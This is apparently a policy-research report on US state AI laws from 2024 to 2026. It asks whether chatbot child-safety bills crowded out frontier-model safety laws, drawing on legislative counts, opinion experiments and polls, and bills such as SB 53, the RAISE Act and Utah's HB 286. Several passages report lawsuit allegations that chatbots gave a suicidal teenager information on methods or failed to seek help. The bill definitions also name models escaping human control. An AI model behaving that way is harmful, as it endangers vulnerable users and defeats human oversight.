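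Chatbot bills were numerous but not unusually likely to pass. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) listed about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states by November. California's SB 1119, signed in September, brought the number of laws to at least 15. Fifteen is 11.9 percent of 126, the same rate as for AI bills in general in 2025. The comparison is rough because the laws and the bills come from different lists. It also understates how willing legislatures were to act, since a state often considers several bills on one subject and needs to pass only one. More than a third of the 37 states with a chatbot bill had a law by July.

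No full-year total for 2026 was available by early December, even in the newest overview, which CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, published on 1 December. CCIA reports that nearly every state in session introduced AI legislation, that California enacted several bills on chatbots and digital replicas, and that Illinois passed a law requiring outside audits of some large frontier developers. The July figures are therefore certain to be too low for the full year, particularly for California. California had not enacted any AI law by 1 July, but by mid-September Newsom had signed several on chatbots and independent audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*).

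### What the totals leave out

A tally gives every law the same weight, although two laws on one subject can affect all of the largest AI companies while dozens on another barely affect the industry. MultiState's list for 2025 has one entry each for SB 53, California's law on frontier models, and an Oregon law that bars anything other than a human from using the title of nurse. Most deepfake laws punish individuals and place no requirements on the companies whose software made the images.

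The number of states with a law is an especially poor measure for frontier models. A law against sexual deepfakes mainly helps people in the state that passed it, so all 50 states would need one to protect everyone. But most leading frontier developers are in California, and they are unlikely to write a separate safety plan for each state. Engine reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and described such laws as a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a standard for the whole market. If that is right, three frontier laws may achieve most of what state law can on the subject, and a fourth would add little unless it was stricter.

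The number of laws passed on a subject can also differ from the attention it received. SB 1047 was probably the most fought-over AI bill of 2024, but it isn't in that year's count of laws because Newsom vetoed it. Many deepfake laws just extend an existing ban on child sexual abuse material to cover AI-made images, and few legislators would want to oppose that change or spend long debating it.

It is even harder to know what legislatures would have passed if nobody had been worried about chatbots. The total number of AI laws grew between 2024 and 2025, so one subject could expand without another shrinking. The first half of 2026 is a better test of whether chatbot laws crowded out others, because the total fell. By 1 July 2025, states had passed 121 AI laws that year, only one on companion chatbots (New York's, since California's came in October). By the same date in 2026, they had passed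 109 that year, including 14 on chatbots. The number of other AI laws therefore fell from 120 to 95, or by 21 percent.

This pattern would be expected if chatbot bills were taking up limited legislative time, but the calendar explains part of it. Texas, Nevada, Montana and North Dakota hold no regular sessions in even-numbered years, and Texas and Nevada alone had passed at least eight AI laws in 2025. In other states, sessions are shorter in election years. Babwah Brennen suspects that federal pressure also played a part. In December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to challenge state AI laws he considered burdensome, but the order named child safety as a subject that federal law should leave to the states. The number of states with a new AI law by 1 July fell from 39 to 29. Republican states were only slightly less likely than Democratic ones to have passed one (61 percent against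 69 percent), so there is no simple partisan pattern.

Most importantly for displacement, frontier laws cannot account for any of the 25-law drop, because states had enacted none by 1 July 2025 and none between January and July 2026. States enacted all three frontier laws in the second half of a year.

### Frontier laws started from zero

No state had a law on the safety of frontier models before 2025. California and New York each passed one that year, and Illinois followed in 2026. Connecticut adopted only one part of this approach, protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers. The number of child-safety laws grew much faster, but the number of frontier laws also grew, and it could not have fallen because it started at zero.

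This finding is stronger than the small numbers may suggest, because the two states that enacted the first frontier laws in 2025 also enacted the first companion-chatbot laws that year. Newsom signed both of California's laws within about a month. If attention to chatbots had pushed out attention to catastrophic risk, the effect should have been visible in these two legislatures, which were the busiest with chatbots, but neither showed it.

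California and New York are arguably unusual. Their legislators are full-time and have more staff than most, so they can deal with two AI problems in a year more easily than a legislature that meets for three months. On this view, the real test is 2026, when the count was 14 for chatbots and 1 for catastrophic risk. A part-time legislature with time for only one AI bill may well have chosen the one about children.

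Some of that probably happened. But these smaller states had not passed frontier laws in 2023 or 2024 either, when there were no companion-chatbot laws to compete with. Chatbot laws could have displaced frontier laws in 2026 only if the states had been about to pass some. According to Babwah Brennen, only a handful introduced frontier bills, and most states are not home to a frontier developer. The federal government also opposed state laws on frontier models while leaving child safety alone, which would have pushed legislators toward child safety even if they had no preference. But Babwah Brennen and colleagues think the attempt in Congress to block state AI laws helped prompt New York's frontier law.

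The count doesn't measure how strong the laws were, and the frontier laws that passed were weaker than SB 1047. Catastrophic risk arguably stayed on the agenda only in weakened form, but the weakening followed the industry's campaign against SB 1047 and Newsom's objections to it, neither of which was about children.

### The broad laws that failed

Algorithmic discrimination was the subject that did shrink. The term means unfair treatment by software on grounds such as race, sex or disability, for example when an employer uses software to sort job applications. Colorado passed the first broad law against it in 2024. The law would have required developers of AI systems, and businesses using them in important decisions, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It would also have required the businesses to assess each system's impact. Broad AI bills failed the same year in California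 and Connecticut.

State legislatures considered dozens of "comprehensive" bills on algorithmic discrimination in 2025, and none became law, according to Babwah Brennen and colleagues. MultiState, which seems to define the category more narrowly, counted about a dozen. Virginia's bill got the furthest, but the governor vetoed it. Colorado's legislators could not agree on how to soften their state's law and postponed it to 30 June 2026.

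Colorado's 2024 AI law never took effect. A lawsuit challenged it as unconstitutional, the US Department of Justice joined the case, and a court put enforcement on hold. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed SB 189, which replaced the 2024 law with notice and disclosure requirements. The new law takes effect in January 2027, and only the attorney general can enforce it. Babwah Brennen calls the year a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination.

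If lawmakers had simply turned from forecast harms to real ones, these bills against discrimination by software should have done well. Such discrimination already happens, and critics in 2023 named bias as one of the problems that the extinction debate drew attention away from. The bills have more in common with the missing laws on fraud, because rejected applicants rarely learn what part software played and so can't testify about it.

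Babwah Brennen and colleagues attribute part of the decline to the Trump administration's opposition to diversity, equity and inclusion programmes, which made discrimination much more divisive than suicide or child abuse. Colorado's law also applied to ordinary businesses that used AI to make decisions about people, while a frontier law such as SB 53 binds a few very large companies. That difference probably helps explain why SB 53 passed and the discrimination bills didn't, even though MultiState classes both as broad.

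State legislation also became narrower outside AI. In the same year no state passed a comprehensive consumer privacy law, and Babwah Brennen and colleagues found a similar move towards targeted rules on cryptocurrency and children's online safety. Concern about chatbots can hardly explain why legislators moved away from broad cryptocurrency laws.

Broad laws on high-stakes automated decisions collapsed, but states kept passing narrower ones. Hayden lists 24 laws from 2023 to 2025 on discrimination and other high-stakes automated decisions, most limited to one use, such as hiring or health insurance. In the first half of 2026, states passed at least six more restricting how health insurers use AI. Colorado now requires a qualified person to make the final decision when AI recommends refusing coverage. New York's Senate also passed a bill modeled on Colorado's old law, with independent audits,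 and sent it to the Assembly in June.

Connecticut is the clearest case of child safety replacing another subject. Its legislators had twice failed to pass a comprehensive law on the developers and users of AI. In 2026 they abandoned that approach and passed SB 5, which combines rules for chatbots and young people's safety with the whistleblower protection for frontier developers, according to Engine and Babwah Brennen. The bill therefore also gave Connecticut its first provision on frontier models.

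## Experiments and polls: does one worry crowd out another?

Legislators answer to voters, so displacement could begin with public opinion. If stories about chatbots and suicide made people less worried about catastrophe, politicians would have less reason to spend time on frontier models. Researchers have tested the reverse, whether reading about human extinction makes people care less about the harm AI is already doing.

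### Does reading about extinction distract people?

The best evidence comes from two political scientists at the University of Zurich. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, describe three online experiments with 10,800 participants:

- **Study 1** (1 February 2024): 3,000 Americans
- **Study 2** (21 May 2024): 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons
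- **Study 3** (13 June 2024): 4,800 Americans

They recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples by gender and ideology. Nobody took part twice. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, each with a short opening text. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

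Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three scales: whether AI was capable of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. Study 1 asked only about capability. The researchers realised afterwards that people might be mixing likelihood and impact in their answers, so Study 2 asked about those two separately. Study 3 used all three scales.

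The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average rating, compared with reading nothing. The figure in brackets is the adjusted p-value, which is roughly the probability of seeing a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of comparisons. The correction matters because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5 percent threshold three or four would appear to be confirmed by chance alone.

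| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI can cause existential harm** (1 to 5) | +0.28 (<0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| **AI can cause existential harm** (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| **AI can cause immediate harm** (1 to 5) | +0.18 (<0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| **AI can cause immediate harm** (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| **Impact of immediate harm** (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |
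| **Likelihood of immediate harm** (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |

The headlines did make people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings of those harms should have fallen, but only one did. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. The drop was less than 5 percent of the scale's range and narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction. When Study 3 repeated the question with more people, all four ratings of immediate harm, including this one, rose slightly, though none of the rises was reliable.

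These experiments are good evidence against a large distraction effect, but a result that is not significant doesn't prove that the effect is zero. The participants also read only five headlines once, whereas real news coverage lasts for months. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary on the result, points out that Hoes called the existential worries "sci-fi doom" when she announced it, so any bias she had probably ran against her own finding. It also argues that people should generally assume claims of distraction are false. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

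### The experiment nobody has reported

Testing the displacement hypothesis requires the reverse experiment, in which people read about present harms and then rate the risk of catastrophe. No published study seems to report one.

Hoes and Gilardi came closest to testing whether reading about immediate harms affects concern about existential risks, because one of their groups read about immediate harms and everyone in Study 3 also rated existential risks. Their article charts each group's ratings but gives no effect size for this comparison, which they did not set out to make. They have published the data, so another researcher could calculate the effect size.

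Even then the answer would be incomplete, because the immediate harms in the study were mainly those of the 2023 debate, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. A story about a named teenager might affect people differently. A better test would show one group a report on a chatbot lawsuit, another a report on AI and biological weapons, and a third something unrelated. Everyone would then rate both risks and divide a fixed number of congressional hearings between the two.

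More recent studies have again exposed people to warnings of catastrophe. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) compared participants' views before and after they read packets of articles. One packet, labelled "Doomsday", emphasised severe, large-scale risks. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people about existential risk before and after a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. People who choose to attend such a talk are not typical of the public.

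The reverse effect might differ from the original one. In Study 3, people rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones, and a less firmly held belief may be easier to weaken. But someone who learns that a company could not stop its chatbot from discussing suicide methods may find it easier to believe that companies could lose control of a more powerful system.

Search data weakly suggest that the two worries rise together. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped after the Setzer suit and jumped much more in August 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" also had a small peak that August, and searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero even during the Bletchley summit, rose as well. If stories about suicide crowded out worry about extinction,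 searches for "AI extinction" should have fallen.

This is weak evidence, because a single month could have had several causes. The dates are also uncertain, since the paper puts the extinction peak in mid-August but the Raines did not sue until the 26th. The paper also advocates using present harms to build support for rules that would also cover catastrophe, so the result suits its strategy.

### Indicators from 2023, and how to repeat them

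Experiments measure opinions, but attention also shows up in money, laws and news. In late 2023, when critics were complaining that talk of extinction distracted from present harms, an analyst who worked in AI governance and leaned towards the catastrophic-risk side checked five indicators:

- **Policy:** Biden's October 2023 order dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risk, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights. The Bletchley summit pointed the other way, since three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk.
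- **Searches:** Google searches for researchers and organisations that focus on present harms mostly held steady or rose after the warnings of spring 2023.
- **Followers:** Several prominent critics of AI companies gained Twitter followers faster than before.
- **Funding:** The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. Its 2021 grant had been $570,000 over five years.
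- **Environmentalism:** Concern about climate change does not seem to have made rich countries neglect air pollution, which many of them had reduced before they took up the climate.

The analyst also built a simple statistical model of the searches. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure typically varies), searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3. Most of the other effects were too close to zero to distinguish from chance. The model assumed that only general interest in AI affected both kinds of search, which the analyst admitted was unrealistic.

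The comparison found little sign of distraction, but it covered only about six months, and foundations often take longer to change their priorities. The same method would work for 2024 to 2026 to test whether attention to harms that had already occurred reduced attention to catastrophic risk. Searches for "AI suicide" or the number of lawsuits would measure the first, and the outcomes would be searches about catastrophe, grants to organisations that work on it, and hearings and bills on frontier models. The Setzer suit in October 2024 and the Raine suit in August 2025 provide two dates for before-and-after comparisons.

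Such a study would have to account for model releases and changes of government, which affect both subjects. It would also need a baseline from before spring 2023, because interest in extinction was likely to fall from that peak regardless of what happened with chatbots. Some policy evidence already exists, since the number of state frontier laws rose from zero to three while chatbot laws were spreading.

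### What polls find about both kinds of risk

Most national polls ask about AI in general. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 50 percent of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2025, up from 37 percent in 2021. Only 10 percent were more excited than concerned. In February 2026, most Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, and more expected it to harm society than to help (Pew Research Center, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found that 65 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

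These figures show that concern about AI as a whole was not shrinking. They can't show one worry replacing another, because someone worried about chatbots and someone worried about biological weapons would give the same answers. Concern about jobs grew especially fast. In March 2026, 70 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56 percent in April 2025, according to Quinnipiac University (2026).

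Fewer surveys ask about each risk separately. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked 400 American voters and 120 AI researchers to rate 18 possible harms. Both groups thought existential risks were much less likely than economic or ethical harms, but more damaging if they happened. Voters rated the harms as more likely and more damaging than the researchers did. Voters who thought civilisational catastrophes were likely also tended to think a financial meltdown was likely, which suggests that many people worry about AI broadly rather than about one danger.

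Hoes and Gilardi also found that participants thought existential risks less likely than immediate ones but rated the impact of both about the same. Taken literally, this would mean that extinction is no worse than biased software. People may be using "impact" to mean how much a problem would affect their own lives, so surveys of this kind are a poor guide to how the public would weigh a small chance of disaster against a common harm.

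A June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries, described by Trippenbach and colleagues, found that 60 percent were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57 percent about its effect on jobs. About 60 percent were concerned about losing control of AI, both in this survey and in other polls since 2023. People therefore worry about these risks to a similar degree when pollsters name each one. Concern about loss of control did not fall over two years in which the first suicides linked to chatbots became public, although the survey came before the Raine suit.

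The same paper reports a tougher test, in which 1,063 Americans compared 18 campaign messages in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children second and those about existential risk last.

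Campaigners can reasonably conclude that warnings about extinction are a poor way to recruit the public. But the method only ranks messages against each other, so some theme must come last even if all six are persuasive. It can't show that concern about children reduced concern about anything else. The messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, and did best with Trump voters and the oldest participants. A biological attack is also a catastrophic risk, so the result is stronger evidence against warning about extinction than against warning about catastrophe in general.

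Few adults have much personal experience with companion chatbots. Only 4 percent use chatbots for companionship and 10 percent for emotional support, according to Pew data reported by The Next Web (2026). Their concern probably comes from the news and from having children or grandchildren. In the message test, people aged 65 and over responded most strongly to the messages about children and jobs.

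### How a forced choice raises the numbers

Advocacy groups have published polls with much larger majorities for child safety. In September 2025 the Institute for Family Studies and the polling company YouGov asked 2,000 Americans whether Congress should give higher priority to "preventing states from passing their own AI laws" or to "passing guardrails to protect children from AI-related harms". In the question's wording, the state laws "could burden tech companies and slow industry growth", and the examples of harm to children were addiction, sexual exploitation and suicide. Ninety percent chose the guardrails, according to *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin*.

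Someone could want Congress both to protect children and to replace 50 sets of state laws with one, which is roughly what Trump's order of December 2025 proposed. The institute nevertheless concluded from the answers that voters clearly did not want Congress to block state laws.

Plainer questions produced smaller majorities. Toscano and Bailey (2025), in *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*, asked 763 voters about legislation "that would block states from regulating AI for ten years", without mentioning children or industry. The 3-to-1 margin is large, but it is a third of the margin in the forced choice. When the institute asked in November about adding such a measure to a military spending bill, 57 percent were opposed and 19 percent in favour (Institute for Family Studies, *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations*,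 2025).

That leaves 24 percent who took neither side, whereas only two of the 2,000 people in the September poll said they didn't know. Excluding the undecided would raise the November figure from 57 to 75 percent (57 ÷ 76). The other 15 points or so presumably come from putting children on one side and technology companies on the other.

A single poll shows the effect more cleanly, because the same people answered every question. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) gives these results from 1,022 voters in May 2025, when the House had just passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of its budget bill:

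| Position | All voters | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Opposes putting the ban in the budget bill | 59% | 50% |
| Congress should not bar state rules, because this could weaken protections for children | 70% | 68% |
| Agrees that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade" | 81% | 78% |
| Prefers protecting children online to avoiding regulation for the sake of growth | 86% | – |

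Support for the group's side rose by 27 points between the first question and the last. A politician who read only the last figure would badly overestimate how many voters objected to the ban.

This effect isn't limited to questions about children. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a Gallup survey in which 80 percent wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9 percent preferred speed. Groups concerned with catastrophic risk get similar numbers by asking similar questions. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, offered a choice between no regulation and mandatory standards, including safeguards against bioweapons and loss of human control. Respondents preferred the standards by 78 percent to 8.

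In that survey, support for banning data centers from the respondent's area also depended on the alternative. It was 57 percent when the other choice was a data center with no AI rules, and 38 percent when the other choice was a data center with safety rules. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59 percent, for national-security testing of the most capable models, to the 78 percent for mandatory standards. A month earlier, the Institute for Family Studies' *By 20-to-1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI* reported a headline figure of 20 to 1 in favor of the White House making sure AI was safe for society, children and families, compared with less than 3 to 1 for the national-security version.

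Even so, there is public support for regulation. CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland, found that majorities in both parties favoured all five proposals they considered, although many people accepted the argument that regulation could harm innovation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to choose between packages of rules that differed in their aim, who would regulate, and whether regulation was national or international. Those who saw AI mainly as a risk preferred safety over innovation much more strongly than others did, but their views on who should regulate differed little from other people's.

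None of these questions required people to choose between protecting children and preventing a catastrophe. The results, 90 percent for one and 78 percent for the other, came from different pollsters using different wording and do not show which goal voters would put first.

### Why public worry doesn't settle the matter

A person can become more worried about chatbots without becoming less worried about bioweapons, but a legislature has a fixed amount of time. If a subcommittee holds 12 hearings a year and gives four of them to chatbots, it has eight left for everything else, however worried voters are. The studies by Hoes and Gilardi let participants give high ratings to every risk, which is realistic for individuals but not for a committee chairman. One risk could therefore crowd out another in Congress without any change in public opinion.

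The public also gives lawmakers little guidance about what to do first. In a June 2026 AI Policy Institute poll, 84 percent of voters agreed that loss of control was a serious risk and that Congress should make sure someone addressed it. Agree-or-disagree questions tend to attract agreement, but even a much lower figure would be a majority. Yet Trippenbach and colleagues report that when pollsters don't prompt them, people rank AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. A senator may therefore lose very few votes by ignoring a risk that most voters call serious. The same paper cites research finding that when the public gives an issue low priority, politicians, lobbyists and institutions mostly decide the outcome.

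Large majorities also support child-safety rules, but that hasn't yet been enough to get a chatbot law through Congress. Because both kinds of rule have broad support, public opinion does little to explain which bills advance first.

Evidence of displacement would have to come from inside legislatures. Hearing calendars and lists of sponsored bills are public, so researchers could check whether members who began working on chatbot policy after August 2025 did less on frontier models than before, and less than colleagues who had not taken up chatbot policy. But a legislator may have only one aide for all technology policy, and there would be no record of a frontier-model bill that the aide had no time to draft.

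## State frontier laws and the bills that added child protection

California and New York each enacted separate frontier and chatbot laws in 2025. In 2026, legislators in four other states combined catastrophic risk and child safety in single bills. If people working on frontier risk were using child safety to advance their rules, it should be easiest to see in these combined bills, because anyone can compare their wording with earlier laws.

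### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. They must report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, to the state's emergency office within 15 days. They must also regularly send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law also bars retaliation against employees who report catastrophic dangers.

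SB 53 drops most of the requirements that companies had fought in SB 1047. It does not require developers to be able to shut a model down completely, to hire an outside auditor, or to keep a model off the market if it poses an unreasonable risk. It also does not require companies that rent out computing power to check their customers. Each developer decides how much risk is acceptable, and the state can punish it for breaking its own plan or misleading the public. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that the main duties cover.

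The new law doesn't address Newsom's objections to SB 1047 very well, since it also covers only the largest models and doesn't account for how people use them. It differs in the burden it places on developers, which suggests that this burden mattered more to him than his veto message implied. But he had also asked for rules based on evidence, and the law should at least produce some evidence by requiring companies to disclose incidents and assessments.

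New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that an amendment would make it nearly identical to California's law, as Botero and Zweifel-Keegan explain in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that the bill also lost an audit requirement during months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced.

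Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which brought the audit back:

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **State** | California | California | New York | Illinois |
| **Size test, besides 10^26 operations** | Over $100 million to train | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue |
| **Outside audit** | Yearly | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
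| **Deadline for incident reports** | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Maximum penalty** | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| **In force** | Vetoed | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

Two weeks after SB 53, Newsom signed SB 243, the chatbot law. The two have different authors, and neither deals with the other's subject.

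### How the combined bills defined the two risks

Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* lists Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah as the states that tried to combine catastrophic risk and child protection in their bills. They are four of the six states that Botero and Zweifel-Keegan list as following California and New York. The other two, Massachusetts and Michigan, also considered frontier bills that session.

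The Utah bill, HB 286, is the easiest to read because it keeps the two risks in separate sections. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (Utah Legislature, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model "will materially contribute to a catastrophic loss in a single incident". The loss must meet the same size threshold as in SB 53, and must result from the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

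The bill defines a child safety risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a chatbot will behave towards a minor in a way that, if a human did the same, would count as "intentionally or recklessly" causing death, injury or severe emotional distress. It explicitly covers self-harm.

The child definition, like the catastrophic one it borrows from, depends on whether conduct would be a crime if a person had done it. This avoids arguments about whether software can intend anything, but it fits some of the known cases better than others. A person who gave a suicidal 16-year-old information about methods, as the Raines allege ChatGPT did, might well count as reckless. Someone who listened kindly to a suicidal 13-year-old but never called for help, which is closer to what Juliana Peralta's parents allege, probably would not.

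Risks to children needed a separate definition because the threshold of 50 deaths applies only to deaths "in a single incident." If one chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 different homes, the total would exceed the threshold, but no single incident would.

### The same duty, applied twice

HB 286 would have required a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a "public safety plan" for catastrophe, and a "child protection plan" if it ran a popular chatbot that minors were likely to use. The developer would have had to describe how it does each of these things:

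| | Public safety plan | Child protection plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Follows national, international and industry standards** | Yes | Yes |
| **Assesses the risk** | Yes, using thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Yes |
| **Reduces the risks it finds** | Yes | Yes |
| **Uses third parties to check the risk and the remedies** | Yes | Yes |
| **Updates the plan** | Yes | Yes |
| **Identifies and responds to incidents** | Yes | Yes |
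| **Makes sure its staff carry out the plan** | Yes | Yes |
| **Reviews the risk when deciding whether to release a model** | Yes | No |
| **Protects unreleased models from theft** | Yes | No |
| **Manages risks from its own internal use of models** | Yes | No |

All seven parts of the child protection plan have a counterpart in the public safety plan, and most are worded the same except for the name of the risk. The child protection plan lacks three parts of the public safety plan, two of which have little to do with children. The third omission is odd, because a developer would have had to weigh the risk of catastrophe when deciding whether to release a model, but not the risk to children. For child safety, it would only have had to publish a summary of its assessments before the release.

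The borrowed design in HB 286 would also have let a developer choose the safeguards in its plan and then held it to them. SB 243, by contrast, requires chatbot operators to refer suicidal users to a crisis line. Letting developers choose makes some sense for biological weapons, where nobody is sure which safeguards work, but legislators already had a short list of specific, inexpensive measures for teenagers in crisis.

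The other three bills extended the child-safety duty to "large chatbot providers", companies with at least $25 million in annual revenue and a chatbot with at least a million monthly users. Utah's bill applied only to frontier developers with revenue of at least $500 million, so it would have covered OpenAI but almost certainly not Character.AI.

The best clues about which half came first are two flaws in the Illinois bill, SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. They look like leftovers from provisions written for frontier developers and then extended to child safety. Under the bill, a child safety risk can arise only from a frontier developer's model in a chatbot that the same developer operates. Yet chatbot providers must assess this risk, and many of them have never trained a frontier model. Read literally, the bill would require such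 a company to look for a risk that by definition it cannot create. Nebraska's version corrects this by referring simply to a chatbot. The Illinois audit clause also requires the auditor to check compliance with a "public safety plan", although the bill creates only a joint plan covering both risks.

The bill was also much stricter about catastrophic risk. It required yearly audits only for frontier developers, and it barred only them from using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. That ban restored one of the main duties that SB 53 had dropped. The maximum penalty per violation was $1 million for a frontier developer and $50,000 for a chatbot provider. Nebraska's bill had the same two maximums, and Tennessee's allowed $3 million for a frontier developer's repeat violations.

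### Utah: "an unfixable bill"

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, unveiled HB 286 in January 2026. The launch announcement, Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, included support from two groups that work on AI risk: Encode and the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that promotes laws against severe harm from advanced AI. It also cited a survey in which 90 percent of Utah voters supported requiring developers to have protocols that "manage critical risks and protect children". The question combined the two aims, so the result doesn't show how many voters cared about each.

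A House committee approved the bill unanimously, according to Utah News Dispatch's *White House blocks Utah AI bill*. White House officials then spoke to Fiefia several times over two weeks and urged him not to proceed with it, and a source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that they had offered no changes that would make the bill acceptable. On 12 February they sent a one-sentence memo, White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which declares the administration "categorically opposed" to "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda" and gives no further reason. The bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, said the White House had raised national security concerns but did not explain them when asked, KUER (2026) reported.

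When the bill reached the House floor, Fiefia argued for it by telling the story of "Adam". He presented as fact the Raine complaint's untested claim that the company had rushed its product out to beat a competitor. The complaint attributes the death to both hurried safety testing and the chatbot's answers, so the same case could support both halves of the bill.

The House majority leader had the bill set aside, and it never got a final vote, according to Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). The speaker said he understood the administration's concerns and that lawmakers would keep studying the proposal. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, said in Axios's *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) that the memo had caused "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it".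 The committee vote makes her explanation convincing.

The memo does not make clear which half of the bill the White House disliked. An opinion article in Deseret News (2026) accused the White House of breaking its promise, made in Trump's December 2025 order, to leave child-safety laws alone. But a separate Utah bill on companion chatbots kept advancing after the memo, and events in Tennessee soon made the objection clearer.

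### Tennessee and Nebraska: the frontier half comes out

Tennessee's bill, HB 1898 in the House and SB 2171 in the Senate, originally provided for one safety plan for catastrophic risk and another for children, according to LegiList's summary, *HB 1898* (2026). Its Senate sponsor, the Republican Ken Yager, told the Judiciary Committee on 24 March, "Dear to my heart, it protects children", according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*.

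Two weeks later, on 7 April, he told another committee that he was amending the bill at the White House's suggestion, after a phone call that morning. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said the bill "does not regulate an entity simply because they are a frontier developer" and applies to "only chatbots."

StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026) describes a milder change that left the plans for catastrophic risk in place. But some features it credits to amendments, such as the threshold of a million monthly users, were already in LegiList's March summary. StateScoop was therefore probably working partly from an earlier text, and Yager's own account of his amendment is better evidence.

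The House passed its version 94 to 0 on 16 April, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026). It adopted three amendments that day, but LegiScan's record does not show what they did, so the vote can't count as unanimous support for frontier rules. BillTrack50's *TN SB2171* (2026) records that the Senate bill went back to committee on 15 April and was dead by 24 April, even though the frontier duties had been removed.

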